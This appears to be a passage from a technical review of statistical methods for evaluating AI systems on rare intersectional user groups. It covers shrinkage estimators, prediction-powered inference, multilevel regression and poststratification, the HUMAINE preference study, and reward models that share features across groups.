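$$\theta_{jk} = \tau_0 z + \tau_{\text{sex}} z_j + \tau_{\text{age}} z_k + \tau_{\text{sex,age}} z_{jk}$$

Every $z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. All cells share the first draw, cells of the same sex share the second, cells of the same age share the third, and each cell has its own last draw. The $\tau$ values set how much each part matters, so setting $\tau_{\text{sex,age}} = 0$ gives an additive model. The method needs one $\tau$ for every set of attributes, including the empty set, which means eight for three attributes and 64 for six, far fewer than the 4,096 cells in the earlier example.

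SureMap chooses the $\tau$ values with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates an estimator's squared error without knowing the truth. In the simple case of one weight $w$ for every cell, the formula is

$$(1-w)^2 g + 2dw - d$$

where $g$ is the average squared gap between the direct estimates and the predictions. In the running example $g$ is 0.0125 and $d$ is 0.01. The formula gives 0.0100 for the direct estimate ($w=1$), 0.0025 for the prediction alone ($w=0$) and 0.0020 for $w=0.2$. These match the errors of 10, 5 and 4.5 points in the first table. Because the formula needs no held-out data, every judgment can contribute to the estimates.

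Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on diabetes records, on Llama 3 70B's income predictions from census data, and on recordings transcribed by a small speech recognition model. On the first two, it was more accurate than all the competing methods, including structured regression, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech, it was about as accurate as a James–Stein method. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full dataset so that they had reliable true values to compare against, which means the test did not cover the rarest combinations.

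Removing parts of the prior showed that most of the gain came from the shared average and the effects of single attributes. Adding a separate variance for each pair of attributes made the single-dataset version slightly worse. These results support additive predictions as a starting point, at least for a model that predicts income from census data.

Another version of SureMap combines different organizations' audits of the same model, and each organization needs to share only its group averages and counts. In a test with 50 US states and territories, this halved the typical state's error compared with direct estimates, and it helped even when only one other organization took part. Combining audits is especially useful for a rare combination of attributes because the additional data can come from people who have that combination.

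Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the results toward less disparity and can make a system look fairer than it is. A developer who reports only shrunken estimates would therefore tend to understate gaps between groups, especially where data are scarce.

### Additive harm or something more

An auditor can also use structured regression to test whether harms to intersectional groups are additive. The auditor fits one model with only the separate attributes and another that adds interactions, then tests whether the second improves the fit to the cells by more than chance would explain. For this test, Herlihy and colleagues leave out the penalty and the indicators for individual cells, because those indicators would fit the data perfectly.

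Herlihy and colleagues tested for an interaction between race and gender in five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings from 105 Black and white speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, the test supported an interaction, with p-values below 0.001. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, race and gender still mattered separately, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. Each speaker had supplied about 41 recordings on average, so treating them as independent greatly overstated the amount of information. They conclude that the data support additive harm, though they can't rule out an interaction.

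They also ran the test on simulated outcomes for diabetes patients. When age and race had additive effects, the test found no significant interaction (p = 0.089). When only white patients aged 40 to 59 had a different outcome, it detected the interaction (p = 0.002). But it also falsely detected a strong interaction (p < 0.001) when the outcome depended only on patients' number of diagnoses, even though the model included the average number of diagnoses in each cell. An auditor therefore needs to check for other explanations before attributing a significant result to the combination of traits.

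### Adding a prediction for every response

The methods so far use little information about individual responses. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, add a cheap prediction for every response, including those that no person has rated. Their starting point is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of automatic ones. If the auditor samples responses at random within a group, the estimate of the group's average rating is

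$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated}} (y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the prediction for response $j$, $y_j$ is the human rating, $N$ is the number of responses in the group and $n$ is the number of sampled responses with a human rating. Suppose a language model judge gives a group's responses an average of 72 out of 100, and people's ratings of the sampled responses average 4 points below the judge's ratings of the same responses. The estimate is 72 − 4 = 68.

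With a weak predictor, this estimate can be worse than one that ignores the predictor, so Kawano and colleagues first multiply the prediction by a slope fitted to the data, which is close to zero when the predictor is useless. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, then uses the corrected estimates in a Fay–Herriot model, with each group's average prediction as a regression variable. The predictor therefore reduces the sampling variance $d$ and also improves the value toward which the model shrinks each estimate.

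The test used PRISM's 68,371 ratings, which run from 1 to 100. The 63 groups were combinations of 21 language models and three types of conversation, so the results don't show how the method performs on combinations of user traits. The method used a random 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group, and its estimates were compared with the averages from the full data. The judge, a small OpenAI model, predicted individual ratings only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.40. Its errors largely averaged out within groups, and the correlation between its average predictions and the average ratings for each group was 0.93.

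Direct estimates had a typical error of 2.5 points. The next table shows the errors with the judge alone and with the judge plus facts about each response: its length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

| Typical error (points) | Judge only | Judge and response facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correction within each group | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 2.3 | 1.5 |

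In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7. Coverage across all groups stayed at about 94%.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Kawano and colleagues used a different dataset, with known correct answers. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. The predictor was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. They added one component at a time:

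| Component added | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| None (direct estimate) | 8.2 |
| Pooling toward the overall average | 8.0 |
| Predictor for each question | 7.2 |
| Predictor's average for each type of task | 6.1 |
| Grouping of tasks by benchmark | 5.9 |

Pooling without predictors barely helped, although it had worked well on the diabetes data. This may be because accuracy differed widely between kinds of task, which would make $s^2$ in the Fay–Herriot weight large and the overall average a poor estimate for any one task. Demographic cells may differ less than mathematics questions and instruction-following tests do, in which case simple pooling would help more. If the cells differ a lot, the auditor needs predictors of those differences.

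Good predictors may be hard to find for rare combinations of traits. One predictor in the PRISM analysis was whether the user chose the response, and users rated the responses they chose at 82 on average and the others at 54. An auditor would know users' choices only for cells whose users had already given feedback. A language-model judge needs no feedback, but it may misjudge what an older rural user needs, and correcting it requires ratings from such users. Without those ratings, the model can still produce an estimate from the group's average prediction. Kawano and colleagues describe when to trust such an estimate as an open question.

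The intervals also measure only how close the estimate is to the average of the ratings already in PRISM, while an auditor of user groups would usually want to know about people outside the dataset too. If a cell contained only three people, sampling all of their ratings would leave no error by this definition, but the auditor would still know little about other people with the same traits. The PRISM groups were much larger, and even the smallest had 423 responses, or about 42 in a 10% sample.

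### Choosing a method without knowing the truth

An auditor with a real sample doesn't know the true values, so they can't calculate the errors in these tables. They can instead compare each method's estimates with the averages of held-out ratings, but those averages are noisy too, which makes every method look worse than it is.

Kawano and colleagues derive a score that removes most of this noise. They split each group's ratings into five parts, fit each method to four and compare its estimates with the direct estimate from the fifth. They then subtract the noise in that direct estimate, which they measure by how much the five parts differ. The score needs a last correction because all five parts come from the same sample. If a group's sample happens to be too favorable, every part tends to be as well, and a method that copies the direct estimate looks more accurate than it is.

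Over 100 repeated samples from PRISM, the corrected score and the uncorrected comparison selected about equally good methods, but the corrected score gave a more accurate estimate of the chosen method's error. Its estimate was 1.07 times the true error on average, while the uncorrected estimate was four times the true error. Using separate samples to fit and test the methods overstated the error by a factor of 2.6 or 3.5, depending on the split.

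The score, however, is an average over groups, weighted in the PRISM analysis by each group's number of responses. A method could badly over-shrink a cell with 0.1% of the traffic and still get the best score. Equal weights would give that cell more influence, but a cell with three ratings can't be split into five parts to compare. An auditor can use the score to choose a method that works well across many groups, but not to confirm that the method is right about a particular rare one.

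### When the sample itself is biased

All of these methods assume that the people or responses sampled from a cell represent the rest of it. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which a response the user had rejected was about twice as likely to appear as one the user had chosen, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. A company that mostly reviews conversations after a complaint would get a similar sample.

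The estimates of satisfaction were too low. Larger samples only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so coverage fell far below 95%. Prediction-powered inference did not fix this because its correction relies on the gap between human and automatic ratings in the sample, which was also unrepresentative.

By a rough calculation, the judge could correct little of the bias. Suppose 40% of all responses were chosen ones. The true average rating would be about 65, but chosen responses would make up only 26% of the biased sample, which would average about 61. The judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, whereas users' ratings differed by 28, so prediction-powered inference would reduce the bias only from about 3.7 points to 3.1.

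Rare combinations have the same problem. The few older rural second-language speakers who join an online rating panel are probably more comfortable with technology than most people in their cell. If older and rural raters in other cells are unusual in the same way, the regression prediction has the same bias, and shrinkage pulls the estimate toward a value that is also wrong. Weighting cells by population share would correct the mix of ages and places but not the difference between people who join a panel and people who don't. Kawano and colleagues recommend random sampling with known probabilities because it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone who is missing.

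## Multilevel regression and poststratification

*Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) combines partial pooling with weights for population share. Pollsters have long used it to estimate opinion in places where a national survey reached very few people. Researchers have recently applied it to people's preferences between language models.

### How the two steps work

In the first step, the analyst fits a multilevel model to the survey answers. The model gives a prediction for every cell, including cells with no respondents. In the second step, the analyst averages the predictions:

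$$\theta = \sum_c \pi_c\, y_c$$

Here $y_c$ is the prediction for cell $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the cell's share of the population.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether they are satisfied with an assistant's answers, and none of them is both older and rural:

| Users | Share of population | Number in sample | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, urban | 50% | 800 | 80% |
| Older, urban | 25% | 150 | 65% |
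| Younger, rural | 15% | 50 | 70% |
| Older, rural | 10% | 0 | – |

The unweighted sample average is 77.3%, which is too high because the sample has too many younger urban users. In an additive model, the log-odds are 1.39 for younger urban users, lower by 0.77 for older users and by 0.54 for rural users. This gives 0.08 for older rural users, or 52%. (A multilevel model would also shrink the three observed rates slightly.) Weighting the four groups' rates by population share gives 72.0%.

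If only 30% of older rural users are actually satisfied, the true population average is 69.8%. In that case, MRP reduces the error in the average from 7.5 points to 2.2, but its estimate for older rural users is 22 points too high.

A fuller model also includes interactions, as the Fay–Herriot model does. The prediction for the empty cell stays at 52%, but its interval has to allow for that cell's unobserved interaction. If interactions have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the 95% interval runs from 29% to 74%, before adding uncertainty about the main effects.

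### From state polls to deep interactions

*Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) introduced multilevel regression and poststratification. Pollsters already divided the population into categories and weighted each by its size, but they had to keep the categories few enough for each to contain respondents. Gelman and Little used a multilevel model to predict each category's answer, which let them use many more categories. They tried this on American pre-election polls and compared the results with the outcome in each state. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) did the same for the elections of 1988 and 1992.

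The usual model in this literature adds one term for each personal attribute, such as age or education, and one for the state. The state's term depends partly on a known fact about the state, such as its vote in the last presidential election. If a poll reaches only five people in a state, the model relies on that fact and on the state's demographic makeup.

Ghitza and Gelman (2013) added many interactions between attributes, so the effect of one attribute could vary with the others. Each set of interactions has its own variance, as in SureMap's prior. In *Reevaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, Goplerud (2024) calls such models "deep MRP" and warns that MRP can perform worse if the analyst omits important interactions.

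*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check for this problem. One example is a Twitter survey of 4,364 women about whether they kept their surname when they married. In the sample, 46% had kept it. An additive MRP model lowered the national estimate to 29%, and *raking*, which reweights respondents until each attribute matches the population, lowered it to 26%.

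Giordano and colleagues then calculated how much weight MRP in effect gave each respondent. The weighted sample closely matched the population on each attribute alone, but it had the wrong mix of education levels within marriage decades. Raking got that mix right, even though the mix was not one of its targets. If the effect of education on the choice varied by decade, this MRP model would therefore correct only part of the resulting bias.

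### Tests against known answers

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, ran the broadest of these tests. They took 89 policy questions from large surveys, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans, and treated those respondents as the whole population. For each question, they drew 1,500 respondents at random, used MRP to estimate opinion in every state, and repeated this 200 times.

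The average correlation between MRP estimates and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56. MRP usually beat the plain state averages, but its correlation was below 0.50 for 33 of the 89 questions. The correlation was much higher for questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research (0.81) than for the others (0.51).

The difference came mostly from the state-level predictors. A random sample of 1,500 would include fewer than 20 people in about half the states, so the model's estimates for those states relied on each state's past vote and share of religious conservatives. These predict opinion on abortion well but opinion on many other policies badly. It mattered little how well age, education, gender and race predicted individual opinions. The estimate for a rare combination of user attributes, like the estimate for a small state, can be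 only as good as the predictors.

Elections are a harder test because the poll's respondents may not be a random sample. *Predicting 2016 State Election Results with a National Tracking Poll and MRP* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017) used 9,485 interviews and predicted the correct winner in every state but Michigan in the 2016 American election. MRP did less well in the 2024 British election. Early in the campaign, four MRP models predicted between 382 and 487 seats for Labour, according to The Conversation's *This is the election of MRP polls*. YouGov reports that its model called 92% of constituencies correctly.

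The polling company Survation did worse. Its model predicted 470 Labour seats, with a 95% interval from 439 to 500, and Labour won 411. In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (2024), Hanretty traces most of the error to the model's estimate of Labour's national vote share, which was 40.7%, six points too high. When Hanretty reweighted the respondents to match the actual national result and ran the model again, it predicted 406 Labour seats.

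The model estimated fairly well how a national result would divide between constituencies, but it could not correct for a sample that contained too many Labour voters. Its estimates were also less accurate in constituencies with larger ethnic minority populations. It was still closer to the constituency results than a simpler method that assumes the same swing everywhere, with a typical error of 5.6 points against 7.6.

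### HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied the method to language models in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, and two unnamed models answered every message side by side. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four specific qualities and overall.

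The project recruited for 22 groups, or strata, each defined by one attribute within one country. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and there were three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A participant could belong to several strata, so one person might count as Hispanic, aged 18 to 34 and a Democrat.

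Petrova and colleagues analyzed all the comparisons with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for a given participant is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \alpha\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j), \qquad \Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's general skill and each $u_i$ adjusts it for one of the participant's groups. The factor $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the sum of three adjustments on the same scale as a single one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

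$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu$$

and a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.25$, model $i$ wins 66% of the time, loses 24% and ties 10%.

The regression partially pools the adjustments. For each of the three attributes, it estimates how much groups typically differ, starting from a prior that favors small differences. At the prior's average, a typical adjustment would shift an even contest between two models by only about two percentage points, so evidence for larger differences has to come from the data.

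The last step weights the adjustments by population share:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \alpha\left(\sum_g w_g^{\text{age}} u_{i,g}^{\text{age}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{eth}} u_{i,g}^{\text{eth}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{pol}} u_{i,g}^{\text{pol}}\right)$$

Petrova and colleagues describe the weights $w$ as census data. Neither country's census includes a question about party, so the political weights must come from another source.

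Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest group).

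Some of this movement is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and would change places in any new sample. But the strata were of similar size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the shift for age is about twice as large as the other two.

HUMAINE reveals much less about combinations of attributes. Its three attributes define 36 cells in the United States and 60 in Britain, or 96 in total. Each comparison was judged on five questions, so the dataset's 119,890 judgments represent about 24,000 comparisons, an average of about 250 per cell. The 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so the average cell has less than one comparison per pair.

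The model includes no interactions between attributes. Its prediction for Black Republicans over 55 is the general skill plus separate adjustments for Black participants, Republicans and people over 55. If people in that group consistently chose differently from what this sum predicts, the model would have no term to represent the difference. Every prediction for a combination of attributes is therefore an extrapolation from single attributes, whether or not there is data for that combination. Adding interactions to the model, or holding out whole combinations and predicting them from the rest, would test how good those extrapolations are.

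The three authors work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Their argument that unrepresentative samples give misleading rankings is also an argument for buying Prolific's services. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to reject the results, which others can check using the public dataset.

### A correct average and a badly served cell

HUMAINE's weights and MRP's second step correct an average for the whole population, in which a cell with 0.1% of the population has 0.1% of the weight. If the estimate for such a cell were 22 points too high, as in the satisfaction example, the average would rise by 0.02 points, too little for any poll to detect. Even a perfectly accurate population average would be almost the same whether an assistant failed everyone in the cell or served them well.

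Checking the average is therefore almost useless for judging the estimate for a rare cell. In another field, *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) used MRP to estimate how far people travel and tested it on municipalities left out of the model. Intervals that should have contained the true value for 94% of cells contained it for only 43%, and a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of two. Coverage improved when cells were combined into larger groups, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

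An analyst who only needs an estimate for one cell can stop after the regression and report the cell's prediction and interval. This is ordinary partial pooling, and poststratification adds nothing to it. The weights are useful for a somewhat broader group, such as all older rural users, if the sample's mix of education or first language within that group differs from the population's.

### Weights for an uncounted population

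Pollsters can weight their cells using census counts, but there is no census of chatbot users. HUMAINE's weights describe the general population, which is reasonable for estimating what the public would prefer, but a developer may want to know about the people who use its product. In the satisfaction example, older people are 35% of the population and the MRP estimate is 72%. If they were 15% of users, with the same mix of urban and rural, the estimate would be 75%. Weighting by conversations instead of people would change the estimate again, since some people use a chatbot all day and others once a month.

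The choice of reference data matters even in a country with excellent records. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million invented Korean profiles with official figures for sex, age and province. The largest discrepancy in any subgroup's share was 1.81 percentage points when they used the April 2026 resident register, but 0.56 points when they used the 2024 census count of Korean nationals.

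A developer may know how many users are older and how many are rural, but not how many are both. In the example, 35% are older and 25% are rural, so older rural users could make up anywhere from 0% to 25% of the population. How much their share affects the population average depends on the interaction between age and rural residence. If 52% of them are satisfied, as the additive model predicts, the average falls only from 72.3% to 71.5% as their share rises from 0% to 25%. If 30% are satisfied, it falls from 72.3% to 66.0%.

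*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) turns this calculation into a general method. It searches all the population tables that agree with the known totals and finds the lowest and highest averages they allow. Marbach applied it to Swiss referendums, where the census records age, gender and education but not party. With an additive model, the ranges were narrow enough to tell cantons with high support from those with low support. The ranges widened substantially when the model let the effect of party vary with the other attributes.

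Marbach also cites a proof that the joint distribution doesn't affect the average when the model is fully additive. HUMAINE relies on this property to weight age, ethnicity and politics separately, without using the number of people in each crossed cell. This works because the project averages skill, which is additive, before converting it to a win rate. Averaging the win rates can give a different result. Suppose model $i$ has an advantage of 1.5 for half the population and −0.5 for the other half, and there are no ties. Its average advantage of 0.5 implies a 73% win rate, but it would win 61% of comparisons.

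A developer could instead estimate the missing table from a survey of users. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), using estimated counts makes the final estimates more variable, and the survey must be a large random sample in which most cells appear. That condition is hard to meet for rare combinations.

### Who answers within a cell

A more serious problem is that MRP can fail even with a complete table of users, because it depends on two assumptions that Giordano and colleagues set out. The first is that people in the survey answer like other people with the same recorded attributes. This fails whenever people join a panel for reasons that also affect their answers, as in the biased samples from PRISM described earlier. The second is that every cell in the population has some chance of appearing in the survey. If a cell has no chance of appearing, the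 model's estimate for it is an extrapolation.

Survation's error in 2024 is probably a case of this kind, because the sample still favored Labour after the model adjusted for the usual attributes. Adjusting for better variables can help. The Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* cites an earlier study in which the choice of adjustment variables mattered most to accuracy, and political variables did better than demographics alone. For chatbots, the equivalent might be how comfortable people are with technology or how often they use AI. A developer could ask raters about both, but would also need to know how common each answer is among users.

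### Recruiting people for the missing cells

Instead of predicting the result for an empty cell, a developer can recruit people who belong to it. Weighting can't replace recruitment, because a cell with one respondent out of 1,000 still has only one after weighting. If the developer recruits 200 people from the cell, the cell's estimate no longer depends on the additive prediction. Weights can then scale the cell back to its true share when the developer calculates the population average.

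Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, took this approach for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and the sample is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, which helps to separate disagreement between raters from reward model errors. But balance on three attributes doesn't ensure coverage of cells that also involve rural residence, health or a second language. To cover those, the developer would have to recruit raters for each cell, as Rastogi and colleagues did for 30 cells.

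Zhang and colleagues also found that recruiting the right people is not enough if they never see a response they want. Someone grieving might want a chatbot to draw on their faith, but their choice can't show this if every response on offer is secular.

In a survey of 15,000 people, with a representative sample in each of five countries, participants chose between responses written to reflect different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four candidate responses in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time.

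To remedy this, they asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", and the 15% rose to 60%. Models trained on these more varied responses learned preferences that they had failed to learn from PRISM's original responses, even though those came from 21 different models. Similarly, an older rural rater may need to see a response that accounts for the long drive to a specialist. Adding raters from that cell would help little if none of them saw such a response.

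### Simulating them instead

Respondents simulated by a language model are much cheaper than human ones, and generating enough profiles is easy. The Korean dataset that Song and Hong examined covered all 204 combinations of sex, age and province.

Song and Hong stress that having the right mix of profiles doesn't make the simulated answers accurate. They review evidence that these answers can match people's averages while getting the variation and the relationships between variables wrong, and that they change with the order and labels of the options. Research from 2025 found that models understate the diversity within a group. In the 2026 experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues and by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, described earlier, a demographic profile could make a model's predictions of human ratings worse. The profiles can also be wrong. A 2026 audit of the same Korean data found that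 the generator treated some attributes as independent, so combinations of attributes could fail to match official figures even when each attribute did, an error that directly affects rare combinations.

Flattening would be especially harmful in preference training. If people in a cell split 60/40 between two responses, the correct difference in reward is 0.4. If simulated members of the cell split 95/5, the reward model learns a difference of 2.9, and the policy then amplifies that difference.

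Simulation also understates uncertainty. In the satisfaction example, the multilevel model gave an interval from 29% to 74% for older rural users. If a developer generated 10,000 simulated users and 52% of them were satisfied, the usual formula would give an interval from 51% to 53%. That interval measures only how consistently the language model answers, and it would be far above the true figure of 30%.

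It is safer to treat the simulated answer as one more predictor in the multilevel model, much as Kawano and colleagues did with a language model judge. This still assumes that the simulation is about as accurate for the empty cell as for other cells. Surveying even 25 real respondents from the empty cell would begin to test that assumption.

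## Partial pooling inside the reward model

A developer can use data from other groups to train a reward model for a small group, much as auditors use such data to measure one. People who disagree about which response is better often react to the same qualities, such as length, warmth or detail, and differ mainly in how much they value each one. If so, the reward model can learn to recognize these qualities from everyone's choices, and the developer needs the small group's own choices only to estimate how much that group values each quality.

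### Shared features and a few weights

Most methods of this kind give a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the following reward for a person or group $u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a *feature*, a number that the model learns to compute from the text. All users share the same features, but each user $u$ has their own weights $w_{u,k}$. Training fits the features and weights together. For a new user, the developer can freeze the features and fit only that user's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

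The earlier dataset has 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over 4,096 cells, or about 24 per cell. Suppose a language model summarizes each response in 100 numbers. A separate linear reward for every cell then needs 409,600 weights, about four times the number of comparisons. If the cells instead share five features, each a weighted sum of the 100 numbers, the features need 500 weights in total and each cell needs five of its own, or 20,480 across all cells. The typical error grows with the square root of the number of unknowns, so reducing the unknowns per cell from 100 to five cuts the error by a factor of about 4.5, provided the five features are the right ones.

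A cell with four comparisons still has more unknowns than observations, and a cell with none gives no information about its weights. Sharing features pools information about the qualities of responses, but not about how much each group values them. For an empty cell, the developer has to get the weights elsewhere, such as from the average of all cells or a sum of main effects, and an additive guess can be as wrong here as it was before.

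### Training with known groups

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz apply this structure to groups. They first repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, with max-min training and a separate reward model for each group. The minority roughly matched the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data.

In their remedy, each group's reward parameters are $\theta_u = B w_u$. The matrix $B$ has one column for each shared trait, and the group's weights $w_u$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so every group is a mixture of the same traits. They assume that the reward is a linear function of a fixed numerical summary of the response, and that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to.

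They also derive limits on the error in a group's reward parameters. Leaving out constants and a small correction, the limits are

$$\text{separate models: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{N_u}} \qquad\qquad \text{shared matrix: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the summary, $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails, $N_u$ is the group's number of comparisons and $N$ is the total. For a group with 1% of the data, the second expression is ten times smaller.

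The second limit can't hold for every small group. If a group has no comparisons, its weights appear nowhere in the training loss, so every mixture of traits fits equally well for that group, no matter how much data the other groups have. The mistake seems to come from one step in the proof, which takes a limit on the combined error of all groups, each measured on its own comparisons, and treats it as a limit on one group's error on everybody's comparisons.

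The experiments used two simulated groups and three tasks. In the first task, a small model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also liked them to be short. In the second task, a model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step questions and explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. Max-min training with exact knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

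| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared matrix | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared matrix helped most when the minority was rarest, and on mathematics it did worse than separate models when the minority was 15% or 20%. Differences between training runs probably explain part of the mathematics results, since separate models did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and the shared matrix got slightly worse as the minority grew.

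The third task was general conversation, where the majority cared mainly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, the shared matrix raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. Because the majority was the worse-off group in this task, the method did worse by its own max-min standard.

In all three tasks the groups shared a preference, which suits the method. The tasks also don't test its main advantage for rare combinations, which is having fewer unknowns to fit when there are thousands of cells. With two groups, two shared traits can reproduce any pair of separate linear reward models exactly, and the mathematics task used 16 traits, so the improvement can't come from fitting fewer unknowns.

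### Adapting to a new person

Other methods drop the assumption of known groups and give each person their own weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyze how much data this takes. Suppose $m$ raters each judge $n$ pairs. For a given reward model and a large $m$, the gap between its loss on these data and its loss on the whole population is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most about

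$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss among one rater's judgments, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from rater to rater. More judgments per rater reduce only the first term, so with a fixed number of raters some error always remains. The same limit made 4,000 ratings from ten people equivalent to only about 33 independent ones. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different rater. But one judgment reveals very little about a rater's own weights, so a developer who wants to learn shared features needs many raters and several judgments from each.

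To test the method, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable qualities of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each quality, which makes 8,192 possible users. The reward model had no access to these qualities and had to learn its own features from the users' choices. The researchers then tried the model on 500 new users.

After ten comparisons from a new user, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are much larger, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model also did not improve predictions. A developer who wants useful shared features therefore has to record who made each choice from the start.

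This experiment comes closest of its kind to testing rare combinations, since most of the new users had a combination of tastes that was absent from training. But each user's reward was a plain sum of 13 likes and dislikes, with no interactions between them, so an additive model would also have predicted the new combinations well.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of $K$ *prototypes*, or typical sets of preferences. In one version, each prototype is a point that represents an ideal response. A user's own ideal is a weighted average of these points, and a response scores higher the closer it comes to that ideal. After training on $N$ users, the excess error for a new user who supplies $m$ comparisons is at most of the order of

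$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions in the response summaries. The first term is the cost of learning the shared part, and the second is the cost of placing the new user among the prototypes. More training users reduce only the first term. Unlike the limit in *SharedRep-RLHF*, this one grows without bound when a person supplies no data.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, with a majority of users who always preferred the longer summary and a minority who always preferred the shorter one. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by users in the training data and 91.6% of choices by new users after ten comparisons each. An earlier personalized method reached about 91% for users in the training data but only 55% for new users. The task was easy because users differed only in whether they preferred longer or shorter summaries.

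On real choices between AI-generated images, PAL beat the best earlier model even when it used a single prototype for everyone. Chen and colleagues suspect that such datasets contain little disagreement because the people who collected them gave raters strict rubrics and monitored their performance. No method can learn a minority's taste from raters who were told to apply the same standard.

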